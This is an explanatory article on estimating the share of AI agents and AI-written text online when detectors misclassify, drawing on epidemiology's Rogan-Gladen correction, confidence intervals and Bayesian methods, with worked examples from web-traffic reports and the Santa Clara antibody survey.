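# Correcting counts of AI agents and of AI-to-AI interactions for detection errors

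## What is a count of AI agents, and how do detector errors distort it?

AI agents are software systems in which an AI model chooses each action with little or no human direction. They browse online shops, post on social platforms, submit code to repositories and fill in surveys, mostly through the same pages and forms that people use. Because nobody keeps a register of them, a researcher who wants to know their share of a population collects accounts, visits or survey responses, uses a test to label each one as agent or human, and counts the labels.

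The test labels some people as agents and some agents as people, and the two errors rarely cancel out. A test that labels 97% of accounts correctly can still give a count almost four times too high. The size of the error in the count depends partly on how common agents are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Researchers also use these labels to estimate how often agents interact with one another, and each interaction involves two labels that could be wrong.

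Epidemiologists have long faced this problem when estimating how many people have a disease from imperfect blood tests. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) distinguishes the share of people who test positive from the share who have the condition. It uses "test" broadly to mean any method of classifying individuals, so its arithmetic applies unchanged to accounts and web visits.

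### The unit, the agent and the detector

The unit in a count of AI agents on the internet may be an account, a post, a survey response, a session (one continuous visit to a site) or a request (a single message that a browser or program sends to a server to get one file). In a month, one agent might use one account, start forty sessions and send ten thousand requests. "The share of agents" is therefore undefined until the researcher says which unit is in the denominator.

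The thing counted needs the same care. A scripted bot follows fixed instructions and has no AI model choosing its next step; the older search-engine crawlers, which walk the web copying pages, are of this kind. A person who asks a chatbot to polish a post before publishing it is still a person, because the person decides what to post and when. Only a participant whose actions an AI model chooses, largely unsupervised, is an AI agent in the sense used here. (Accounts that a human and an AI run together fit neither label and need separate treatment.)

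A detector is any rule, test or classifier that assigns the label, from a list of known program names to a trained model. One of the most widely quoted is run by Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a machine-learning model uses features of each request, such as its headers and browser signals, to predict the probability that the client is human, for instance that it would pass one of the challenges websites use to screen out bots. Cloudflare converts this probability to a score from 1 to 99. Its *Bot classes* page labels scores below 30 as likely automated and the rest as likely human. Many detectors similarly apply a cutoff to a continuous score. Raising Cloudflare's cutoff would catch more bots but also misclassify more people.

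Cloudflare's classes separate automated traffic from human traffic, so an AI agent and a script that checks whether a page is still online both count as automated.

### Web traffic in 2026: 57.5% or 0.2%?

On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online, making 57.5% of requests to web content (Tech Times, *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online*, 2026). He attributed the change to agentic AI but conceded that the classification was "a bit messy". In November, *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reported that AI agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. The share of requests made by bots in the first report was nearly 300 times the share of visitors that were AI agents in the second.

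Most of that gap comes from a difference in what was counted, not from detection errors. Prince's figure, from Cloudflare's public dashboard Radar, is a share of requests, whereas Packer counted visitors. Suppose an online shop has 1,000 visitors, of whom 998 are people who open five pages each and two are agents that open 1,000 pages each. A perfect detector would put agents at 0.2% of visitors but 29% of page requests.

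The two counts also have different targets. Packer's "agentic" traffic means AI assistants that operate a real browser for someone, such as Claude Duet or Grok Bot. Cloudflare's figure covers all automated traffic, and AI systems were a small part of that when the company last broke it down in detail. Its review of 2025 put AI bots at an average of 4.2% of requests for HTML pages, excluding Google's dual-purpose crawler, which alone made 4.5%. Crawling to gather training data made up the overwhelming majority of AI crawler traffic. Visits prompted by a user's question grew more than fifteenfold that year from a tiny base, but in the third quarter of 2026 they were still only 3.7% of AI crawling, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a vendor's compilation of Radar data. These shares make it hard to read 57.5% as a measure of agents, but they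 don't limit how many agents there could be, because Radar recognises AI bots by the name a program declares and an agent driving an ordinary browser need not declare one.

The bot share also depends on which requests are counted. Cloudflare's *Glossary* explains that the bot-versus-human chart by default covers only requests for HTML, leaving out images, scripts, fonts and the calls that programs make to one another. With all content types included, TechnologyChecker puts the bot share for June 2026 at 34.8%, so people made a minority of HTML requests that month but a clear majority of all requests. The choice of content also affects the claim that bots had just overtaken people for the first time. Cloudflare described Radar in December 2025 as covering all content types, and on 20 May 2026, two weeks before Prince's post, Cloudflare (2026) announced a content-type filter for the chart.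 Among HTML requests, bots appear to have overtaken people before June. The company's review of 2025 put the human share of these requests at 47% on 2 December 2025. Weiss (2026), in *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, put the non-human share above half for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 30.5% of all web traffic.

Packer tried to compare similar populations. The same service that found 0.2% agents labelled 44% of visitors as bots of some kind, while Radar was by then showing 60% or more. But Packer's code runs only in clients that execute JavaScript, which excludes the simplest bots. In Radar's figures for requests that return JSON, a data format that web applications use, the bot share was 39%. Using this comparison reduced the gap from at least 16 points to 5, with no change to either detector.

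Other counts fall between these, each with its own unit and target. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, attributes 35% of visits to bots and describes 28% of that bot traffic as AI-related, or about a tenth of all visits. Its category "AI agent", meaning a system that uses a real browser to complete tasks for a person, is not among the fifteen most active types, the smallest of which has a 0.2% share. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a figure from the data company 51Degrees whose unit is the session and whose target is bots from AI companies, mostly crawlers.

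Nearly all of these numbers come from firms with a commercial interest in bot or agent traffic. Cloudflare sells bot management and runs a system through which publishers charge crawlers. Its report *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) says that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but the evidence it gives is the share of all traffic that is non-human. Known Agents sells agent analytics. Packer sells the detector behind the 0.2% figure, though the post notes that a low figure is an odd advertisement for agent detection, which makes the figure slightly more credible. Packer also notes that neither customer base is a random sample of the web, because sites with a bot problem are the most likely to sign up for bot protection.

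Correcting Cloudflare's figure for detector errors would give a better estimate of the share of HTML requests that are automated, and correcting Packer's would better estimate the share of JavaScript-capable visitors that are agents. The corrected figures would still be far apart because they measure different things. Error correction does not replace choosing the unit and target, which comes first.

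A count of agent sessions is even harder to use without the total number of sessions. A study from Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics tool, covered 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites. Packer works out that this is about 23 per site, which would be around 0.05% of sessions if the average site had 50,000 a month, or around 0.25% if it had 10,000.

### The four outcomes of a detection

If the unit and the target are fixed and the detector is the only remaining source of error, each account has one of four outcomes. An agent is a true positive if the detector flags it and a false negative if the detector misses it. A human is a false positive if flagged and a true negative if not.

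Two probabilities describe how well the detector performs. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags an agent. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it does not flag a human, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. Measuring either one requires running the detector on accounts whose status is known from some other method. The label treated as true in such a test is called the reference label, and good reference labels for AI agents are hard to get.

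Write π for the prevalence, the true share of agents among the accounts, and q for the flagged share. Flags come from two places. Agents make up a fraction π of the accounts and the detector flags a fraction Se of them, which contributes π·Se. Humans make up the other 1 − π and it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

In an invented example, a social platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are agents. Its detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, which few people would call bad.

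| | Truly agents | Truly human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 90 of the 100 agents but also flags 297 of the 9,900 humans (3%). A researcher who counts flags therefore reports 387 agents, or 3.87% of accounts, when the true count is 100, or 1%. Only 90 of the 387 flagged accounts are agents, a precision of 23%.

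Precision is easily confused with sensitivity, because both can be loosely described as "how often the detector is right about agents". Sensitivity is the share of agents that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged accounts that are agents. Precision therefore changes with prevalence even if the detector does not. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* simulates medical tests across a range of prevalences and finds that the predictive values change while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. So a vendor's claim that "90% of the accounts we flag are bots" cannot be applied to another platform unless the two have a similar share of bots.

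The example also shows that when agents are rare, false positives distort the count much more than missed agents do, because the detector checks 99 humans for every agent. If an engineer improves the detector until it catches every agent but leaves the false-positive rate at 3%, it flags 397 accounts, and the count is slightly worse than before. If the engineer instead leaves sensitivity alone and cuts the false-positive rate to 0.3%, the detector flags about 120 accounts, which is close to the truth.

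In Packer's 0.2%, false positives can't make up more than 0.2% of visitors, so the specificity must be about 99.8% or better. That is a demanding standard, but even a detector that meets it leaves the true share of agents unknown. A detector with a specificity of exactly 99.8% would flag 0.2% of visitors if none were agents. A detector that never flagged a human but caught only one agent in ten would also flag 0.2% if agents made up 2% of visitors. Someone who knows Se and Sp can tell these cases apart by solving the formula for π.

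### Where the two errors cancel

The count is too high when false positives outnumber false negatives and too low when it is the other way round. In symbols,

q − π = (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − π(1 − Se)

As prevalence rises there are fewer humans to flag by mistake and more agents to miss, so the difference falls steadily. Setting it to zero and solving for π gives the prevalence at which the flagged share happens to be correct:

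π = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se))

For the detector in the example, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10), or 23%. It is a coincidence that the precision worked out above was also 23%. The detector overcounts agents when prevalence is below 23% and undercounts them when it is above. The following table shows the results of applying the same detector to 10,000 accounts at different true shares of agents.

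| True share of agents | Agents | Flagged accounts | Agents among the flagged | Flagged ÷ agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 0 | – |
| 0.2% | 20 | 317 | 18 | 15.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 387 | 90 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 500 | 735 | 450 | 1.5 |
| 23.1% | 2,308 | 2,308 | 2,077 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 4,500 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 7,260 | 7,200 | 0.91 |

The overcount at the top of the table is proportionally much larger than the undercount at the bottom. The detector counts 300 agents on a platform with none and 317 on a platform with 20, so in this range the count mostly reflects the false-positive rate. Where agents are the majority, the count is off by less than a tenth.

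At the cancellation point, the total is correct, but 462 individual labels are still wrong because the detector misses 231 agents and flags 231 people as agents. These errors affect any analysis that uses the individual labels, such as a study of what the accounts labeled as agents post or whom they reply to.

Higher specificity lowers the cancellation point. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* (Challen, Chatzilena and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with a specificity of 99.75% and a sensitivity of 80%. Such a test overstates the prevalence of any condition rarer than about 1.2% and understates the prevalence of anything more common, which agrees with the formula. At a true prevalence of 0.5%, about 0.65% of results should be positive, and at 2%, about 1.8% should be.

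Challen and colleagues mainly study what happens when an investigator combines many such tests. They simulate a panel of 20 tests, one for each strain of a bacterium, which counts a patient as positive if any test is positive. Each test has a false-positive rate of only 0.25%, but the panel's rate is about 5%. The prevalence below which testing overcounts rises from 1.2% for a single test to 22% for the panel. If the component tests are 98% specific, the prevalence measured by the panel is four times the true prevalence of 10%. Web detectors often have a similar structure, with one signature for each known product and a rule that flags a visitor who matches any of them, so every product added to the list adds false positives. However, Challen and colleagues assume that the component tests' errors are independent, whereas one odd browser configuration might set off several signatures at once.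 The combined false-positive rate would then grow more slowly as signatures are added.

### Comparing groups and dates

Comparisons between counts may still be correct when the counts themselves are wrong. A detector that overcounts agents everywhere may still show correctly that one platform has more agents than another, or that the share of agents is growing. This depends on whether its error rates are the same on both platforms or at both times.

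Collecting the terms in π turns the flagged-share formula into a straight line:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·π

The second bracket is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags agents and humans at the same rate, in which case the flagged share does not depend on π. If Se and Sp are the same in two groups, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels the first term and leaves J times the true difference. In the running example J is 0.87. Platforms with 1% and 5% agents show flagged shares of 3.87% and 7.35%, so the true gap of 4 percentage points shrinks only to 3.48.

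Detector errors distort ratios much more, because the false positives stay in both the numerator and the denominator. The second platform has five times as many agents as the first but appears to have only 1.9 times as many. If the share on one platform doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged share would rise from 3.87% to 4.74%, an apparent growth of 22%. This matters in practice because people usually describe the spread of agents in growth rates.

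A comparison between groups can fail altogether when the detector's error rates differ between them. If prevalence is 1% and sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups, but the detector wrongly flags 3% of humans in the first and 6% in the second, it will flag 3.87% of the first group and 6.84% of the second. The second group seems to have nearly twice the share of agents, but the whole difference comes from false positives. Even if the true share in the first group were 2%, its flagged share would rise only to 4.74%, so the group with more agents would appear to have fewer. *Windfalls and pitfalls*, on measurement error in genetics, makes the general point that errors related to the outcome can inflate a relationship, erase it or reverse its sign.

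Unequal error rates are a realistic worry. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, examined Botometer, a classifier that many academic studies had used to estimate how many Twitter accounts were bots. Over three months, they collected its scores for 4,134 English-speaking and German-speaking accounts that they could treat as verified bots or verified humans. The scores were imprecise, especially in a language other than the one the tool was built for. A study that used Botometer to compare bots in English and German political debate could therefore have reported a difference between the countries that came from how the classifier handled the two languages. The bots of 2020 were mostly simple scripts, but a detector of AI agents that relies on writing style could fail in the same way.

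Detector errors can also differ between dates. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests on Cloudflare Radar rose by about two percentage points and stayed up. TechnologyChecker noticed that the step came on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and inferred that Cloudflare had changed what it classifies as automated. Cloudflare had posted no explanation, so this is a guess, but a sensible one, because crawlers and their operators have little reason to change their habits in three countries overnight. A trend fitted through that month would have shown bot traffic accelerating, even if only the classification had changed.

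### Why a larger sample does not help

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not detector error. The detector in the example wrongly flagged 3% of the humans, which produced 297 false positives. In a sample a hundred times larger, it would produce 29,700. As the sample grows, the flagged share converges to q.

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the flagged share. With 10,000 accounts, the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 4.2%. With a million, it runs from 3.83% to 3.91%. Both intervals exclude the true value of 1%, and the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns researchers with very large datasets that an estimate can be very precise but biased.

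Habibzadeh and colleagues simulated a population in which 20% of people had a disease. They drew 200,000 samples of 300 people and applied a test with a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 90%. The share testing positive varied between samples but averaged 27%, and averaging over all 60 million tests did not bring it closer to 20%.

Their real example is an undercount. In the principality of Andorra, researchers tested 70,389 people for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus and found 6,816 positive, or 9.7%, with an interval from 9.5% to 9.9%. The test had shown no false positives when its accuracy was measured, but it missed about 8% of past infections. A test with a specificity of 100% has a cancellation point of zero, so it undercounts at every prevalence. Correcting for the missed infections raises the estimate to 10.5%, which is outside the interval based on the survey's size.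 The corrected interval is also far wider, from 8.2% to 12.9%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the test's error rates, which were measured in a study of 96 people.

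## How can the true share be recovered from known error rates?

The flagged share depends on the true share of agents through a straight line, q = (1 − Sp) + J·π. A researcher who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can use the line in reverse and work back from the flagged share to the true one. The physician Walter Rogan and the biostatistician Beth Gladen set out this correction in 1978, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives

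π̂ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where the hat marks an estimate. On the invented platform with 10,000 accounts, the detector had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 and flagged 3.87% of accounts. The formula gives 0.0087 / 0.87, which is 1%, the true share.

The same calculation works with counts. If all 10,000 accounts belonged to people, the detector would flag about 300. It flagged 387, or 87 more. Replacing one human with one agent adds 0.87 flags on average, because an agent has a 0.90 chance of being flagged and a human has a 0.03 chance. So 87 extra flags point to 100 agents. The correction recovers the total but doesn't identify which of the 387 flagged accounts are agents.

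Machine-learning researchers know the method as "adjusted classify and count". It belongs to quantification learning, the branch of the field that estimates the size of each class instead of labeling individual items. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, write it with a matrix that holds the probability of each label for each true class. Inverting the matrix turns the observed shares into estimates of the true ones. With two classes this is the Rogan-Gladen formula, but the matrix can be larger, so a detector that separates people, scripted bots and AI agents needs nine probabilities and three equations. In their simulations, 20% of users belonged to a minority group and the classifier mislabeled 20% of each group. The uncorrected share came out at around 30%. The correction removed the bias, but the estimates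 varied more from sample to sample, and much more once the classifier recognized fewer than 80% of a group's members. (Corrections that use a detector's full scores can reduce this variation.)

The extra variation comes from dividing by J, which enlarges any error in the flagged share. The error grows by 15% when J is 0.87 and becomes five times as large when J is 0.2. The formula can't be used when J is 0 because it would require dividing by zero.

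### Negative shares

Studies have only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and when agents are rare, the corrected share depends heavily on specificity. The following table keeps the 387 flags and the sensitivity of 0.90 and changes only the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Flags expected if all 10,000 accounts were human | Corrected share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 250 | 1.57% |
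| 0.970 | 300 | 1.00% |
| 0.965 | 350 | 0.43% |
| 0.960 | 400 | −0.15% |

Lowering the assumed specificity by half a percentage point cuts the estimated share of agents by more than half, and lowering it by a full point makes the estimate negative. Sensitivity matters far less here, since assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 raises the estimate only from 1% to 1.13%.

A negative share means that the detector flagged fewer accounts than the assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. Chance can explain a small shortfall. With a specificity of 0.96 and no agents, the number of flags would average 400 with a standard deviation of about 20, so 387 is unremarkable and the platform may have few agents or none. With a specificity of 0.95, the platform should produce about 500 flags even if it has no agents, and 387 is five standard deviations short. No true share of agents could explain that, so the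 assumed specificity must be wrong for this platform. Such a value could come from testing the detector on people already suspected of being bots.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) treats such conflicts as information, because they rule out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. On the example platform, a specificity much below 96.1% (one minus the flagged share) is not credible. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) suggests that when the formula gives an impossible share, it may be better not to correct the share until the researcher has found out whether the error rates apply.

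Many researchers truncate the estimate, reporting a negative share as zero. For a single platform, zero is closer to the truth than any negative number. But a reader who sees "0%" cannot tell whether the estimate was just below zero or so far below that the error rates must be wrong. The online calculator from Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, prints "<0" instead.

Truncation also biases averages. Across many platforms with no agents, each with 10,000 accounts and its own test of the detector on 1,000 verified humans, about half of the corrected shares would be negative, and the average of all the shares would be zero. After truncation, the average would be about 0.26%, even though the true share is zero. Anyone who averages corrected shares or fits a trend to them should keep the negative values.

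### Verified humans and verified agents

The error in a corrected share has three sources: the sample of accounts, the test of sensitivity and the test of specificity. Let n be the number of accounts in the study, n₁ the number of verified agents used to measure sensitivity and n₀ the number of verified humans used to measure specificity. The approximate variance of the estimate is

[q(1 − q)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / J²

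Each term is the ordinary sampling variance of a proportion, multiplied by the square of how much the estimate changes per unit change in that proportion. An error in sensitivity affects only the accounts that are agents, so its weight is π², while an error in specificity affects all the human accounts and has weight (1 − π)². When agents make up 1% of accounts, the second weight is almost 10,000 times the first.

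Suppose the researcher measured the detector's error rates on 200 agents and 1,000 humans.

| Source of error | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 10,000 accounts | 0.22 points | 11.5% |
| Sensitivity, from 200 agents | 0.02 points | 0.1% |
| Specificity, from 1,000 humans | 0.61 points | 88.3% |

The estimate is 1%, with a combined standard error of 0.65 percentage points. Adding 1,000 verified humans lowers the standard error to 0.49, while adding 1,000 verified agents leaves it at 0.65. Increasing the study's sample from 10,000 accounts to a million lowers it only to 0.61. If the two kinds of label cost the same, the variance is smallest with about 56 verified humans for every verified agent. However, verified humans are harder to obtain, because researchers must prove that each account belongs to a person, whereas they can produce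 as many verified agents as their budget allows by running them.

When agents are rarer, more verified humans are needed to measure the detector's false-positive rate precisely enough. The count that put agents at 0.2% of web visitors covered 9.8 million visitors, so its sampling error was negligible. But if the detector's false-positive rate were 0.1%, half of the reported share would be false positives. Measuring that rate to within 0.04 percentage points would take about 25,000 verified human visitors.

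Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with very few known negatives. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had tried the same kind of test on 221 people with HIV and 32 without, and one of the 32 tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1% if two had.

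As agents become more common, the advantage of verified humans shrinks. With these test samples, sensitivity contributes more to the variance than specificity once agents exceed about 20% of accounts. When half the accounts are agents, sensitivity contributes 15 times as much.

### Confidence intervals

The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the example platform, this interval runs from −0.3% to 2.3%, so the study has not shown that the platform has any agents. A researcher who treated the measured error rates as exact would get an interval of 0.6% to 1.4% and conclude that the platform does have agents.

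Even the wider interval relies on a large-sample approximation that works badly when a test produces few errors. If a detector flags none of 1,000 verified humans, its estimated specificity is 100% and the last term of the variance is zero. Yet a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would also flag none of them about one time in twenty.

Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed an interval in 2014 that handles this case. Their method adds one correct and one incorrect result to each of the detector's two tests, so that no estimated error rate is exactly zero. For example, a detector with no false positives in 1,000 is treated as having had one in 1,002. The method also adds about four imaginary accounts to the study, half of them flagged. It then recalculates the share and its variance from the altered counts, and shifts the interval slightly because the errors are not symmetric. For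 the example platform, the interval runs from 0% to 2.2%.

Flor and colleagues tested this interval and several others on almost a million simulated datasets. The older intervals, most of which treat sensitivity and specificity as known, contained the true prevalence much less often than the intended 95% of the time. The Lang-Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one both came close to 95%. The simulations drew the true prevalence evenly from 0% to 100%, so few of them resemble a search for rare agents. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations closer to that case, with a prevalence of 1.2% and 371 known negatives. At a specificity of 99.6%, the usual large-sample interval contained the true prevalence in 89% of runs. The figure was 98% for an "exact" interval, which includes every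 prevalence allowed by at least one combination of error rates compatible with the test data.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what is known about each quantity beforehand, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treat π, Se and Sp all as unknown. In their basic model, the number of positive results in the survey depends on all three through the flagged-share formula, the number of positive results among known positives depends on Se, and the number of negative results among known negatives depends on Sp. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of the three values from the posterior, so combinations that better fit the prior and the data appear more often. The spread of π across these draws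 shows the combined uncertainty from the survey, Se and Sp.

Because the prior allows only values between 0 and 1, the estimate cannot be negative. But the survey alone cannot determine three unknowns, so the model still needs outside information about the error rates, either from tests of the detector or expert judgment expressed as a prior.

Flor and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method over the traditional ones. They found it slightly more accurate than the Rogan-Gladen method, mainly where the Rogan-Gladen estimate was impossible. Their test somewhat favored the Bayesian method, because its prior and the process that generated the data both gave every prevalence from 0% to 100% the same probability. That prior poorly describes what researchers expect when agents are rare. It also pulls the estimate upward when there are no agents, much as truncation does, though the interval still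 reaches down to about zero.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In early April 2020, a team led by Eran Bendavid at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After weighting the sample to match the county's population, the team estimated in its first report that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded, and a death rate among the infected of 0.12% to 0.2%. Estimates of that death rate from other outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

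The result depended on the test's specificity. Gelman and Carpenter counted two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, a specificity of 99.5%. With that value and a sensitivity of 80%, the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the raw 1.5% to 1.3%. But if the specificity were 98.5%, false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results. The 401 samples don't rule this out, because an exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate reaches 1.8%.

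The team then gathered more test data, for a total of 3,324 known negatives from 13 studies. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the team's revised estimate as 1.2% before weighting, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%. Two groups reanalyzed the survey. One of them, Cai and colleagues, included Bendavid and another member of the original team. The table gives their 95% intervals, all without demographic weighting.

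| Analysis | Evidence on specificity | Interval for the share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Gelman and Carpenter, basic model | 2 false positives in 401 | 0% to 1.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, exact interval | 3 false positives in 371 | 0% to 2.1% |
| Cai and colleagues, exact interval | 16 false positives in 3,324, pooled | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, error rates vary by study, weak priors | 13 separate studies | 0% to 16% |
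| Gelman and Carpenter, error rates vary by study, stronger priors | 13 separate studies | 0.1% to 2.1% |

Both groups found that the first set of known negatives was too small to rule out a prevalence of zero, but they disagree about whether the larger set was enough to do so. Cai and colleagues pooled the 13 studies, which assumes that the test had the same specificity in all of them. They also argue that the true specificity may have been higher than measured, because some of the supposedly negative samples came from people tested during the pandemic who may have had antibodies. Gelman and Carpenter object to this kind of pooling because the error rates in the 13 studies differ by more than chance would produce, so another laboratory's specificity is only a rough guide to the specificity in Santa Clara. Their objection seems stronger, since it rests on the same data as the pooled analysis.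 The practical difference is that their interval includes a prevalence near zero, which the pooled analysis excludes.

The upper limit was as high as 16% because sensitivity was uncertain. Only three studies had measured it, and with weak priors the model could not exclude a sensitivity below 10% in Santa Clara. A test that missed nine infections in ten could return 1.5% positives from a population in which about 15% had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter narrowed the interval by adding a prior that sensitivity does not vary that much between laboratories, which is reasonable for one antibody test. It would be harder to defend for a detector of AI agents, which may catch nearly every copy of one product and miss another entirely. The variance formula therefore supports favoring verified humans only if the agents in the test resemble those in the field. Testing two hundred copies of one agent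 gives a precise estimate of sensitivity for that agent but very little information about others.

### A correction on AI-written papers

Researchers have started to use the correction on AI text. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, saying that language models were producing too many of them. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked this claim against papers arXiv had posted, but could not get data on submissions that moderators had rejected. They looked for text generated by a language model, including in papers by people who used one to write, so their results are not counts of AI agents.

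They used two detectors, Pangram and Alpha. Pangram is a commercial classifier that labels each paper. Alpha estimates the AI-generated share of a group of papers from the adjectives in them, without labeling individual papers. To measure false positives, they ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha attributed 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the other papers to language models.

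They therefore applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to the Alpha estimates, with a separate false-positive rate for each type of paper. The corrected shares for 2025 were 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers. These imply uncorrected shares of about 38% and 20%, so the correction cut the gap between the two types from 17 points to 9. Using the 1.9% false-positive rate for both types would have left reviews at 36%.

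The correction assumes that Alpha misses nothing. If its sensitivity were 0.80, the corrected shares would be about 37% and 24%. Pangram's uncorrected estimates were 43.3% and 23.3%, which suggests that Alpha does miss some AI text, although the two tools may also be measuring somewhat different things. The false-positive rates are also uncertain because they come from older papers than the ones they correct. Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge that these rates may have changed, as they would have if people had begun to use language models' vocabulary in their own writing.

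The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. Because reviews were only about 8% of computer science papers in 2025, AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one using Pangram's labels and almost eight to one using the corrected Alpha estimates.

### What the correction assumes

The Rogan-Gladen formula requires that the sensitivity and specificity measured in the test also hold in the field data. Berry and colleagues state the condition more exactly. The share of agents may differ between the test data and the field data, but the features that the classifier uses must have the same distribution among agents in both, and likewise among humans.

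The correction can fail if the people on the platform differ even modestly from the verified humans used to measure the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of people who write in their first language and 12% of those who write in a second. If second-language writers are 10% of the verified humans, the measured false-positive rate is 3%. If they are 20% of the people on the platform, the actual rate there is 4%, and the correction gives an agent share of 2.1% when the true share is 1%. The confidence interval does not include this error, because it covers only chance variation in the test.

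An estimate of the overall share requires only that the average error rates match. Correcting the share in each subgroup with the same two rates also assumes that those rates hold within every subgroup. If the same detector is used on a platform where 10% of people write in a second language and 1% of accounts in both groups are agents, the corrected overall share is 1%, as it should be. But the corrected share is −0.1% among first-language accounts and 11% among second-language accounts, so the study would wrongly report that nearly all the agents write in a second language.

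The remedy is to measure the error rates separately in each group, as Elazar and Antoniak did for false positives. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, did this on a much larger scale, with 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. In their Bayesian model, specificity varies with the detector, the language, the type of domain, the length of the text and how widely other sites link to the domain. Sensitivity varies only with the detector and the language, because the AI text with known labels comes from four benchmark datasets, whereas pages from before 2022 supply plenty of human text of every kind. They estimate that in August 2026 AI had written or edited the text on about 24% of pages, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. This narrow interval depends on AI text in the benchmarks being about as easy to detect as AI text on the web.

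## What does checking a subsample by hand add?

A researcher who borrows error rates from another dataset has to assume that the detector makes the same errors in the new one. Checking some of the study's own accounts removes that assumption. The researcher draws accounts at random from the platform, finds out by other means whether each is an agent, and compares these reference labels with the detector's. (How to get such labels, and how often they are wrong, is a separate problem.)

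Epidemiologists call the borrowed evidence an external validation study and a hand-checked subsample an internal one. *Exposure Measurement Error Correction in Longitudinal Studies With Discrete Outcomes* calls the assumption behind the external kind "transportability". Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging External Validation Data* that existing data are attractive because new validation data can be costly, but that researchers may have to adjust for systematic differences between the validation sample and the study sample.

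A random subsample needs no such adjustment. If the detector often flags people who write in a second language, and they make up 20% of the platform, they will make up about 20% of the subsample too, even if the researcher doesn't know that language matters.

The disadvantage is that the labels describe only one population. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about AI models that grade other models' answers. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, they can be reused for each new model, but methods that correct the average error directly need new labels for each model. Similarly, a team tracking agents on twenty platforms would need a hand-checked subsample from each platform.

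### Borrowed precision

With an internal subsample, the researcher can also use precision, the share of flagged accounts that are agents. The researcher can then calculate the total number of agents directly by multiplying the number of flagged accounts by the precision, multiplying the number of unflagged accounts by the share of them that are agents, and adding the results. Both shares depend on how common agents are on the platform, so using values from another platform can badly distort the count.

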